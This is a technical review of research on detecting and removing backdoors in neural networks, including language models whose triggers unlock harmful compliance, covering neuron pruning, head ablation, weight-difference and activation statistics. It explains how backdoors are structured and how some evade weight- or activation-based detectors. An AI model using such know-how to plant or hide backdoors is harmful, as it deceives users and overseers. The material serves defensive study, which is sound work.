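Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, present DeCNIP, a method that weakens individual neurons. They tested it mainly on five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. DeCNIP first searches for word sequences that trigger the backdoor. It then selects neurons whose average activation on harmful requests with these triggers is much higher than on requests without them, or has the opposite sign. Finally, it multiplies the weights of those neurons by a small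 number, the damping factor.

DeCNIP changed about 0.1% of the neurons. Average attack success with the original triggers fell from 65.18% to 2.52%, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, programming and following instructions. Llama 2's average conversation score, for example, fell from 6.38 to 6.19. This fits the separation view, in which a few neurons carry the backdoor and contribute little to anything else.

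However, when Li, Han and colleagues set the damping factor close to zero, which almost deletes the neurons, performance on all three tests collapsed. Ordinary answers therefore depended on at least some of these neurons, and the models kept working under milder damping because it left part of the neurons' output in place. The exact factor therefore matters, but the paper gives its default as 0.1 in one place and 0.01 in another.

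The collapse doesn't prove that neurons carrying the backdoor have a special role in the original task. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen neurons might also do damage, particularly if they included a few with very large activations. The paper's ablation experiments vary which weight matrices DeCNIP changes and how strongly it damps them, but they don't compare the selected neurons with random ones.

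The activations do give a reason to expect the two tasks to share neurons. In the middle layers of a backdoored Llama 2, adding the trigger to harmful requests made their activations more like those of harmless requests and less like those of harmful requests without the trigger. Li, Han and colleagues conclude that the trigger makes the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless. A backdoor of this kind can use the same neurons that the model uses to answer ordinary questions, and needs extra ones mainly to detect the trigger.

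The 2026 post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* reports a less favourable result for attention heads, the components that carry information between words in a language model. Its author fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary requests paired with normal answers and triggered requests paired with a fixed apology. To rank the heads, the author replaced each head's output on an ordinary request with its average output on triggered requests and measured how much more likely the apology became. The author then set the output of the highest-ranked heads to zero and tested the model on 256 new requests.

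Removing two or more heads made ordinary answers worse, and the model began to refuse some harmless requests. Attack success was 99.22% with two heads removed, the same as with none, but fell to 84.37% with four removed and 74.22% with 32. Removing heads therefore never weakened the backdoor without also harming the original task.

The point at which the damage began is less certain than the overall pattern. Before any heads were removed, about 74% of the model's ordinary answers were good, but this estimate comes from 256 requests and has a standard error of nearly three percentage points. Setting a head's output to zero can also disrupt later layers that depend on its usual output, so the author suggests using the head's average output instead. Removing just one head improved ordinary answers, and the author suggests, with low confidence, that this may have undone some of the damage from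 fine-tuning on poor-quality data.

DeCNIP did much better on the same base model. In one of its tests, the backdoor used the same trigger, "Current year: 2024", and the backdoor's attack success rate fell from 82.92% to 1.94%. But that backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, while the one in the post made it refuse harmless ones. The methods also changed different components, so we can infer little from the difference in results about how much sharing between the two tasks is normal in Qwen.

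A fall in attack success can also exaggerate how much of a backdoor is gone. In the post's experiment on Llama 2, removing 32 heads seemed to reduce attack success to 65.23%, but many of the answers counted as failed attacks were refusals in slightly different words. When the author counted every refusal, attack success was about 99%. Heads that seemed to carry the backdoor may have affected only the wording of the refusals.

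### When to expect overlap

Tasks that use similar inputs and require similar outputs have more reason to share neurons. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, give a way to measure how similar a backdoor is to the original task. They represent each task by a probability distribution over inputs and labels. If $P$ is the distribution for the original task and $Q$ is the one for the backdoored model's task, the backdoor distance is

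$$d(P, Q) = \sup_h \left(\mathbb{E}_P[h(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[h(x,y)]\right)$$

Here $h$ can be any rule that gives each labelled example a score between 0 and 1. The formula uses the rule that best tells the two distributions apart. The distance ranges from 0, when the tasks are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common.

The distance depends heavily on how often the trigger appears. If a yellow square never occurs in ordinary images but occurs in 1% of the examples in $Q$, a rule that checks for the square separates the distributions by 0.01. If the square occurs in 50% of them, the distance is 0.5, although the model has to learn the same behaviour in both cases.

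A small distance also doesn't mean that the tasks agree. Suppose 1% of film reviews mention Ed Wood and 60% of those are negative. If $Q$ contains the same reviews but labels every review that mentions him as positive, the distance is 0.006. This is smaller than the distance for the square at 1%, even though only the Ed Wood backdoor contradicts the original task's labels.

Comparing the tasks' inputs and outputs separately is more useful than comparing the tasks overall. Tang and colleagues found that existing attacks made the tasks only slightly more similar overall, because the attacks didn't make inputs and outputs similar at the same time. The definition of similarity doesn't involve neurons, but it suggests where the tasks are likely to share them. The robot trained to put a cup on the plate instead of a bowl can reuse most of its movements, while recognizing a yellow square on a stop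 sign requires a new detector.

Sharing doesn't have to cause interference, since both of the robot's tasks can benefit from a neuron that detects plates.

### What deleting neurons can settle

If both losses rise when researchers delete a neuron, the trained network depends on it for both tasks. If neither rises, the neuron may still be important, because another neuron may do the same job and hide the effect of deleting it.

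Deletion can also miss a neuron that helps the backdoor by switching off. The trigger switches off the outline neuron with weights (1, −1), so deleting that neuron changes nothing when the trigger is present. The original-task loss rises but the backdoor loss doesn't, so the neuron appears to serve only the original task, even though switching it off is part of how the backdoor works. DeCNIP can miss such neurons too, because it doesn't select a neuron if the trigger lowers its activation without changing the sign.

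Pruning a finished network can't show what its neurons did before the backdoor. Qi and colleagues inserted a trigger detector into trained classifiers, taking over channels that the original task needed. The detector did nothing for that task, so deleting it would remove the backdoor without any further loss of useful channels. Pruning would therefore make the two tasks look completely separate. Detecting the takeover requires the original model or a matched control, and a test of whether restoring the lost function brings clean accuracy back.

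## What does the size of a weight update reveal?

The size of a weight update shows how much training changed a model's weights, but not how much it harmed the original task. A small change to one weight may raise the original-task loss far more than a large change to another, and some changes don't affect the model's outputs at all. Comparing weights is more useful for locating a backdoor than for measuring this harm, though it can miss a backdoor.

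### Four measures of change

The simplest measure is the raw difference. For a group of parameters, such as a layer, it is the length of the vector of changes:

$$\|\Delta\| = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\theta_i^{\text{after}} - \theta_i^{\text{before}}\right)^2}$$

Some studies add up the absolute changes instead, as Lin and colleagues did in their unlearning experiments. Both measures depend on the number of weights in the group. For example, changing each of a million weights by 0.001 gives a length of 1, while changing each of 100 weights by 0.05 gives a length of only 0.5, although each weight moved 50 times as far.

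The relative difference divides the raw difference by the length of the original weights, $\|\Delta\| / \|\theta^{\text{before}}\|$. An update of length 0.1 is a 10% change in a group of weights of length 1, but a 1% change in a group of length 10. This makes layers easier to compare, but it exaggerates changes to parameters that started near zero. The relative difference is undefined for a group of biases that all started at zero.

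Both measures include everything that training did, whether or not the backdoor caused it. To isolate the backdoor's part, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, subtract the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of a backdoored model fine-tuned on the same task. They call the result a backdoor vector:

$$\text{BV} = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$$

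When both models start from the same pretrained weights, those weights cancel, so the backdoor vector is the difference between the two updates.

Update gain compares the lengths of the two updates. Searches of the literature turned up no paper that defines it, so the name has no settled meaning. A working definition, for one group of parameters, is

$$G = \frac{\|\theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{before}}\|}{\|\theta_{\text{control}} - \theta_{\text{before}}\|}$$

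where the control is a matched control. Ma and colleagues made a related comparison between backdoor and conventional training, but they reported ranges of weight magnitude, not a ratio of updates.

Update gain can fail to reflect a difference that the backdoor vector shows. Suppose two weights start at (1, 0). Control training moves them to (1.1, 0), and backdoor training moves them to (1, 0.1). Both updates have length 0.1, so the gain is 1, as if the backdoor had made no difference. The backdoor vector is (−0.1, 0.1), which has length of about 0.14.

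### Why a high ratio can mean little

Suppose backdoor training changes one layer by 0.30 and control training changes it by 0.10, so the gain is 3. In another layer the changes are 0.02 and 0.002, so the gain is 10, although backdoor training changed this layer only a fifteenth as much as the first. Researchers who report a gain should therefore also report the sizes of both changes. If neither run changes a layer, the gain is zero divided by zero. This happens often with LoRA, which trains adapters for chosen layers only.

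The gain also depends on the training settings. Under plain gradient descent, doubling the learning rate of only the backdoored run doubles its first step, and therefore the gain after that step. Doubling it for both runs leaves that gain unchanged. Over a longer run, a shared learning rate can also affect the gain, because one model's weights may converge while the other's keep changing.

The choice of optimizer can matter just as much. If the first gradient in a layer is ten times as large in the backdoored run as in the control, plain gradient descent moves the layer ten times as far, for a gain of 10. Adam, a common optimizer, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so on the first step it moves almost every parameter by about the learning rate in both runs. The gain is close to 1 for the same model and data.

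A control run that is too short inflates the gain. If the weights move at random, their typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 400 steps take them about twice as far as 100. If every step points the same way, 400 steps take them four times as far. Researchers who create the control by deleting the poisoned examples can shorten it by accident, because each pass through the data then takes fewer steps. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) kept the triggered prompts in their controls' training data and paired them with normal answers, so the controls saw the trigger as often as the backdoored models did.

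Chance differences between runs affect the backdoor vector more than the gain. The random seed determines, among other things, the order of the training examples. Pawlak and colleagues compared the ordinary fine-tuning updates of models trained on the same task, using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On CIFAR-100, the cosine similarity between updates was 0.565. If two such updates both have length $L$, the difference between them has length

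$$L\sqrt{2(1 - 0.565)} \approx 0.93L$$

Subtracting one clean model from another could give a vector almost as long as either update, even though neither model has a backdoor. The gain would correctly be 1, because the updates are equally long. To find out how much of a backdoor vector is due to chance, researchers can train several clean controls and check whether the backdoored model is further from them than they are from one another.

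Chance differences could also hide how concentrated a backdoor is. Pawlak and colleagues scored how concentrated their vectors were, from 0, when all weights change by the same amount, to 1, when only one weight changes. On CIFAR-100, ordinary updates scored 0.327, and backdoor vectors from two attacks scored 0.330 and 0.333. By this measure, the backdoor vectors were about as spread out as ordinary updates. But if chance differences in the other weights make up most of the vector, a few weights could still carry the backdoor, as Ma and colleagues propose for their agents.

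### Size is not harm

Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and its original-task loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(10a^2 + 0.1b^2\right)$$

The loss is lowest at $a = b = 0$. Changing $a$ by 0.5 raises the loss by 1.25, but changing $b$ by 0.5 raises it by only 0.0125. The raw difference is 0.5 in both cases, and if control training changes each parameter by 0.05, the gain is 10 for both. $b$ would have to change by 5 to raise the loss by 1.25.

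The numbers 10 and 0.1 are the loss's curvatures, which say how quickly its slope changes along each parameter. For a small update $\delta$, the change in the original-task loss is approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}} \approx g_{\text{orig}} \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures. The first term, which reflects the angle between the update and the clean gradient, is zero at a minimum.

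The full matrix has one entry for every pair of parameters, far too many to compute for a large model. A common shortcut uses one number per parameter, the Fisher information, estimated by averaging the squared gradient over clean examples:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The Fisher-weighted update, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i \delta_i^2$, estimates the harm to the original task. It gives more weight to changes in sensitive parameters, so it is usually a better guide than the update's size alone.

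#### Finding a backdoor is a different calculation

Curvature can also help to locate a backdoor, but then it works the other way round. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel*, model fine-tuning as a process in which random noise in the gradients moves the weights. Under their assumptions, a parameter's average squared change is proportional to its curvature on the training data. They look for parameters that moved much further than clean data would predict, using the score

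$$r_i = \frac{\delta_i^2}{F_i}$$

If we use the curvatures as $F$ in the two-parameter example, changing each parameter by 0.5 gives a score of 0.025 for $a$ and 2.5 for $b$. By this score, $b$ looks a hundred times as suspicious, even though the change in $a$ did a hundred times as much harm. A high score therefore doesn't show that a weight update damaged the original task.

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and four text-classification tasks. They moved suspicious weights back towards their pretrained values and briefly fine-tuned the models on clean data. The average attack success rate fell from 98.79% to 23.60%. It fell to 38.10% when they selected weights using only the squared change, and to 63.28% when they used only the inverse of the curvature.

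In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues knew which weights carried the backdoor because the attack had put it in the numbers that represent the trigger word. Of these weights, 98.7% ranked in the top 1% by the score and 95.4% by the squared change alone. So size can be a good guide to a backdoor's location when the attack makes unusually large changes to a few known weights. They say their method depends on the backdoor entering during fine-tuning, and on fine-tuning behaving like the noise process in their theory.

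#### Where the harm estimate fails

The Fisher-weighted update treats each parameter separately, so it doesn't account for changes that cancel or reinforce one another. Suppose the original-task loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)^2$, which has a curvature of 1 for each parameter, and both parameters start at 0. Raising $a$ by 0.5 and lowering $b$ by 0.5 leaves the loss unchanged, but half the curvature-weighted sum of squared changes gives an estimated rise of 0.25. If both parameters rise by 0.5, the estimate is still 0.25, but the true rise is 0.5.

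The estimate also depends on where researchers measure the Fisher information. For example, once backdoor training has switched off the outline neuron on clean stop signs, the neuron's weights have zero gradient on those images, so their Fisher information is zero. An estimate based on the finished model would therefore show no harm from changing these weights, even though the change disabled the neuron. Measuring at the original weights avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues average the Fisher information along the straight line between the original and final weights, which includes points where the neuron is still active.

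This estimate of the Fisher information can also be zero at the original weights even where the loss is curved. If the model fits every clean example perfectly, its gradients are zero, and so is the estimate. For example, with one parameter and a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$, the gradient at $\theta = 1$ is zero but the curvature is 1.

Clean examples may also be scarce. Zhang and colleagues gave their defence eight per category, which is too few to test every skill that an update might harm.

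Loss sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, gives only an upper limit on the harm from a weight update of a given size. If the original-task loss has sharpness $s$ at its minimum, a small update of length $d$ raises that loss by at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}sd^2$. Ma and colleagues suggest monitoring sharpness during training to detect backdoors, but they note that little is known about what else can make sharpness abnormal.

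### Different weights, same outputs

Two networks can compute the same function with very different weights. For example, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 4 also multiplies its activation by 4. Dividing its outgoing weights by 4 then restores its original contribution to the next layer.

Suppose the outline neuron has incoming weights (1, 0), a bias of 0 and an outgoing weight of 1. After this rescaling, the incoming weights are (4, 0) and the outgoing weight is 0.25. The raw difference is 3.09 and the relative difference is 219%, yet the network gives the same output for every input. A curvature estimate is also wrong here. If the loss is half the squared error in the neuron's contribution on a clean stop sign, the second-order formula predicts that the loss will rise by 2.53, but it doesn't change.

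The order of the neurons in a hidden layer doesn't affect the network's output either. If two neurons swap places along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer receives the same total. But subtracting the old weights from the new ones then compares each of the two neurons with the other, and the difference can be large.

Fine-tuning usually leaves each neuron with roughly the same function, so it makes sense to subtract the weights of two models that started from the same weights. Networks trained from different random starting weights may use different neurons for similar functions, so even a very large weight difference is a poor measure of how differently they behave.

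### A test on backdoored language models

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested how much these equivalent weights matter in practice. They backdoored Qwen3.5-4B, a language model, in several ways and compared each backdoored model with the original. One backdoor trained the model to mention whales when the prompt contained a trigger string, which it did on 94% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it.

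They compared three kinds of difference between the backdoored and original models:

- **Weights.** Each layer of a language model reads from and writes to a shared vector called the residual stream. The method subtracts the original matrices that write to this stream from the backdoored ones, and takes the strongest directions of the difference.
- **Activations.** The method averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first few words of 10,000 ordinary texts.
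- **Outputs.** The method lists the words that the backdoored model favours more than the original one does on ordinary text.

The first two methods translate directions inside the model into words. The plain versions apply the model's output layer directly. Other versions first apply the J++-lens, a matrix that estimates how a direction in a middle layer affects the final output.

The table gives the position of the highest-ranked whale-related word, such as "whale" or "ocean", in a list of 72,558 words. A lower number is better.

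| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Neurons reordered and rescaled | Only reading matrices trained | Trained to leave no trace on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, plain | 28 | 2,032 | 3,007 | 17 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 101 | 261 | 1 |
| Activations, plain | 131 | 131 | 4 | 13,983 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 2 | 1 | 368 |
| Outputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8,582 |

Reordering and rescaling left the model's function unchanged, so the activation and output rankings stayed the same, but the weight rankings became much worse. In the model where only the reading matrices were trained, the writing matrices were identical to the original ones, so a method that uses only writing matrices could not detect any change. That model's behaviour was similar to the ordinary backdoored model's but not identical, because it came from a separate training run.

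The best activation method and the output method therefore still found a backdoor that the weight methods missed. The contrast is weaker for the plain activation method, which ranked a whale word only 131st in the ordinary backdoored model. The J++-lens weight method did slightly better than that even with the neurons reordered. One way to undo the reordering would be to match the two models' neurons before subtracting, but this wouldn't help with the model whose writing matrices never changed.

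The opposite happened in the last column, where training discouraged whale words on clean prompts. The activation and output methods mostly failed to find the backdoor, but the weight methods still found it. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of method.

The results for another backdoor show why these comparisons need matched controls. Its trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. In the version trained with LoRA, the J++-lens weight method ranked a refusal word first, but it ranked refusal words just as high in the control, which had learned to refuse those requests with or without the trigger. The ranking is therefore evidence that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, but it doesn't show that a trigger switches refusal off.

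Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for triggers by looking at the reading matrices, whose changes show what a model has learned to respond to. For three of the five backdoors, a trigger word ranked first or second. It also ranked high in the controls, because their training data contained the same triggers.

The experiments used one model size and one training run per backdoor. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples carried the backdoor behaviour, so the strongest directions in the weight difference had a good chance of including it. With a small share of poisoned data, those directions might mostly reflect ordinary fine-tuning. The rankings also measure how visible a backdoor's words are, not how much performance the model has lost on its original task.

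### What transfers between backdoors

A backdoor vector has a direction as well as a length, and researchers can use the direction to test what two backdoors have in common. Pawlak and colleagues first added increasing amounts of one backdoor vector to a clean CLIP model, from none of it up to the full vector, which gives the backdoored model. The attack success rate rose steeply while clean accuracy stayed about the same, so moving these models a long way in the backdoor's direction did little harm to the original task.

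Adding a second backdoor vector strongly reinforced the first backdoor when the two attacks differed only in their random seed or in the trigger's position on the image. The effect was weaker when the attacks had different target labels or came from different datasets.

Transfer didn't always work in both directions. Some triggers were fixed patterns, which do nothing to a clean model, while others exploited a weakness already present in the pretrained model. Adding a small amount of a fixed-pattern vector strengthened a backdoor of the second type, but the reverse didn't happen. Cosine similarity alone can't explain this difference, because it is the same whichever vector comes first.

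The cosines are hard to interpret without a baseline. They were between 0.60 and 0.72 for vectors from attacks that exploited an existing weakness, and between 0.39 and 0.47 for vectors from fixed-pattern attacks. If two backdoor vectors use the same clean model, that model's chance differences appear in both. If the chance differences in all three models were equal and independent, the cosine would be 0.5 even if no model had a backdoor. The fixed-pattern cosines would then not be evidence of shared structure, though they would be if each vector used its own clean model.

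Another experiment averaged the weights of one backdoored model with those of nine clean ones, which leaves a tenth of the backdoor vector. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, the attack success rate was 0.26% for the fixed pattern and 84.01% for the trigger that exploited an existing weakness. The 84.01% overstates the effect of the remaining tenth, because that kind of trigger also works on models without backdoor training.

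Pawlak and colleagues also tried to weaken an unknown backdoor by subtracting the vector of a different backdoor, whose trigger was a white square. On ImageNet100, this reduced the attack success rate in the averaged model from 84.01% to 66.83%. On CIFAR-100, the rate fell from 27.29% to 20.65%, a small drop given that it varied by about 12 points between runs. Against a stronger attack on ImageNet100, it barely fell, from 99.99% to 99.83%. The backdoors seem to share some structure, but not enough for one backdoor's vector to remove another backdoor. These operations also assume that the effects of weight changes add up. Pawlak and colleagues expect this of large pretrained models, but they tested only image classification with CLIP-like models.

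Subtraction didn't improve performance on the original task. On ImageNet100, clean accuracy fell slightly, from 85.91% to 85.53%. Averaging ten clean models had given 85.88%, so the backdoor had caused no measurable loss for subtraction to repair.

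## What do activation statistics reveal?

Activations show how a model's weights behave on particular inputs, which comparing weights alone can't. A change in a neuron's activations on clean inputs can be a sign of suppression. Most statistics in backdoor research instead measure responses to the trigger, which helps locate the backdoor but is weak evidence of damage to the original task.

| Statistic | What it helps to find | Inputs needed | Models needed |
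|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation and dormancy score | Suppressed neurons | Clean | Backdoored model, plus the original or a matched control |
| Class separation | Suppressed neurons | Clean, with correct labels | Backdoored model, plus the original or a matched control |
| Trigger-activated change | Neurons that respond to the trigger | The same inputs with and without the trigger | Backdoored model |
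| Pre-activation entropy | Neurons that respond to the trigger | The poisoned training set | Backdoored model |
| Batch-normalization mismatch | Neurons that respond to the trigger | Clean | Backdoored model |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature shift | Features that respond to the trigger | Triggered | Backdoored and original models |
| Cross Activation Shift Distance | Whether two training runs changed a model in similar places | Any chosen set | The starting model and both trained versions |

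### Dormant neurons

A dormant neuron is barely active on original-task inputs compared with the rest of its layer. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) scores neurons by their average activation and counts a neuron as dormant if its score is at or below a threshold, $\tau$. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the score of neuron $i$, in a layer of $H$ neurons, as

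$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x|a_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x|a_j(x)|}$$

The numerator is the neuron's mean absolute activation and the denominator is the mean for the whole layer, so an average neuron scores 1.

Because the score is relative, a neuron can become dormant without changing at all. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and backdoor training makes one of them ten times as active on clean inputs:

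| Neuron | Mean before | Score before | Mean after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 3.64 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The layer's mean rises from 1.0 to 5.5. With a threshold of 0.2, only D is dormant before the training, but B, C and D are all dormant afterward. A researcher who counted dormant neurons would conclude that the backdoor had suppressed B and C, although neither had changed.

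A tenfold rise is extreme. Lin and colleagues measured a gap of about threefold between a backdoored network and a clean one. If A rose threefold, the scores of B and C would fall to 0.5 and 0.45, still well above the threshold.

The score can also miss real suppression. If every neuron in the layer became half as active, all four scores would stay the same. Dividing both sets of activations by the original model's layer mean avoids both errors. B and C then keep their scores of 1.0 and 0.9, and a layer-wide drop in activation shows up in every neuron's score.

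*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon* uses a threshold of zero in its first analyses. This also avoids the false alarm, because a change in the layer's mean can't turn a positive score into zero. But it would miss a neuron whose activation fell from 1.0 to 0.01.

Ordinary training also creates dormant neurons. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that their share grows throughout training in DQN agents, which learn to estimate the value of each possible action. Counts of dormant neurons before and after backdoor injection therefore need a matched control too.

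### When the mean misleads

A neuron helps to tell categories apart through the differences in its activation between them, which its mean doesn't capture. For a neuron that helps to recognise stop signs, a simple measure of those differences is

$$d = \frac{|\mu_{\text{stop}} - \mu_{\text{other}}|}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu_{\text{stop}}$ and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ are its average activations on stop signs and on other signs, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within each group. The table shows four ways that training could change such a neuron. Half the images are stop signs, and the last column gives the accuracy of the best single cut-off if activations in each group are roughly normally distributed.

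| Neuron | Mean, stop signs | Mean, other signs | $\sigma$ | Overall mean | $d$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 98% |
| All activations divided by 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 4 | 98% |
| All activations lowered by 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 98% |
| Groups closer together | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.8 | 66% |
| Groups more spread out | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 84% |

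Dividing the activations by a constant or subtracting a constant from them reduces the overall mean but loses no information. Later layers can compensate for the division with larger weights, as with the rescaled outline neuron, and for the subtraction with a different bias. In the last two rows, the overall mean is unchanged, but the neuron distinguishes stop signs from other signs much less well.

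A neuron may also have a low mean because it responds only to a rare category. If it outputs 5 on the 1% of images that show one unusual sign and zero on the rest, its mean is 0.05, but the network may depend on it to recognise that sign. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon* acknowledges that neurons with low activations could in theory affect what the network computes. Conversely, a neuron that outputs 5 on every image has a high mean but carries no information about which sign is present.

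*Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) argues that in modern architectures, the size of a neuron's activation often does not reflect how much the neuron can still learn. In an agent that learned to control a simulated dog from images, resetting the neurons with low dormancy scores did not restore the agent's ability to learn. This result concerns future learning, not performance on a task the agent already knows, but it is another reason not to treat a low score as proof of lost function.

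Researchers can also look for changes in a model's predictions on clean inputs. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) did this for object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in an image and label them. It counted how often each category appeared in a detector's predictions before the detector discarded overlapping boxes. In clean detectors, the proportions closely matched those in the training data. In backdoored detectors, they were clearly different under all three attacks, even though the images contained no trigger.

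This is evidence that backdoor training changed how the detectors handle clean images. It doesn't show how much accuracy they lost, because the final step might discard many of the extra predictions. A detector could also predict every category in the right proportion and still attach the labels to the wrong objects.

### Trigger-activated change

The most direct way to find neurons that respond to a trigger is to add it to an input and see which activations change. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, define the trigger-activated change of neuron $i$ as

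$$\text{TAC}_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[a_i(T(x)) - a_i(x)\right]$$

where $T(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added. Some studies average the size of the change and ignore its sign. If the trigger raises a neuron's activation by 1 on half the images and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the signed average is 0 and the unsigned average is 1, so the choice can decide whether a researcher finds the neuron.

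Trigger-activated change is a poor measure of suppression. These are its values for the outline neuron after the kinds of training described earlier:

| Training | Clean activation | Triggered activation | Trigger-activated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Small steps, triggered input only | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| One step of 0.5, triggered input only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small steps, both inputs | 1 | 0 | −1 |

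The change is largest in the neuron that still does its original job perfectly, and zero in the one that backdoor training switched off.

The original task may also depend on a neuron that shows a large change. Iwahana and colleagues write that researchers think of neurons with strong responses to the trigger as less essential for normal predictions, but this isn't true of every backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of Gaperon, a family of language models with triggers that switch the output to another language. In that study, the attention heads that the trigger activated largely overlapped with those that encode the output language in ordinary text.

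#### Estimating the change without the trigger

Defenders usually don't know the trigger, so they can't measure trigger-activated change directly. Iwahana and colleagues use clean images to estimate it in the layer just before the classifier's output. They assume that the change in that layer is small, because attackers keep triggers inconspicuous, but enough to make the network choose the attacker's label.

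For each category $k$, they look for the smallest single vector $s_k$ that would make the network assign every clean image to that category:

$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|s_k\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k - w_j)\cdot(s_k + z_i) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j \ne k$$

Here $z_i$ is the layer's activations for image $i$, and $w_k$ is the output weights for category $k$. The condition requires category $k$ to score at least as high as every other category on every image. Backdoor training tends to move the boundary of the attacker's category closer to the clean images, so the vector for that category should be unusually short.

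To find it, Iwahana and colleagues expressed each vector's length as a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies from the average over all categories. They tested six attacks on ResNet-18 networks, with 10% of the training data poisoned.

| Dataset | Categories | Lowest z-score, clean network | Lowest z-score, backdoored networks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −1.48 | −2.35 to −2.92 | −2.0 |
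| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | −1.52 | −2.66 to −4.65 | −2.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | −2.45 | −4.18 to −6.85 | −3.5 |

In every backdoored network, the attacker's category had the lowest z-score. But the same threshold doesn't work for every dataset. A threshold of −2.0 would wrongly flag the clean TinyImageNet network, partly because the lowest of 200 values usually lies further from the average than the lowest of ten. With ten categories, a z-score can't go below −3, so −2.92 is almost as extreme as possible on CIFAR-10. A defender with a new dataset would need several clean networks to set a threshold, and the table has only one for each dataset.

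Iwahana and colleagues report that the estimated vector correlates strongly with the true trigger-activated change. They then fine-tuned the networks to classify clean images correctly even with the vector added. On CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 99.71% to 2.43%, and clean accuracy from 93.73% to 92.24%.

The drop in attack success is weaker support for the estimate than it seems, because using the vector of a randomly chosen category at each step still reduced attack success to 4.73%. Finding the right category mattered more for clean accuracy, particularly on TinyImageNet, where accuracy was 58.88% with the right vector and 53.81% with random ones. Both figures are below the networks' 62.16% before the defence, so there is no sign that removing the backdoor restored lost performance on the original task.

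#### Sharpness-aware training

How a network is trained can change how strongly its neurons respond to a trigger. In *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) wanted to make poisoned training images easier to find. They first measured the absolute value of trigger-activated change in networks trained with several attacks and poisoning rates. The average of the two highest values had a correlation of 0.71 with how well detection methods separated poisoned images from clean ones. Poisoned images tended to be harder to find when the network responded weakly to the trigger.

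Training networks on poisoned data with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) raised trigger-activated change in the neurons where it was high, and in some cases lowered it where it was low. SAM also gave larger weights to the neurons with the strongest responses.

This result describes the pattern across a layer, not changes in particular neurons. Zhang and colleagues ranked the neurons separately in each network and compared values at the same rank, so the tenth-ranked neuron in one network may do something quite different from the tenth-ranked neuron in the other. The comparison shows that SAM concentrated the response to the trigger in fewer neurons. It does not show that neurons with a weak response recovered any original function.

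Zhang and colleagues also prove, for a small ReLU network with two categories, that a SAM step raises a neuron's pre-activation on a poisoned example more than an ordinary training step does. This holds if the neuron is active on that example and pushes strongly enough towards the attacker's label. The proof doesn't cover neurons with weak responses, so the evidence for the decreases is only empirical.

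SAM also increased the spread of the networks' features among clean images of the same category. In the stop-sign example, more spread lowered the neuron's accuracy while its mean stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the features before detection. For one attack, one detection method detected 32.9% of poisoned images with neither step, 60.4% with rescaling alone, 90.6% with SAM alone and 94.6% with both.

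### Two-peaked distributions

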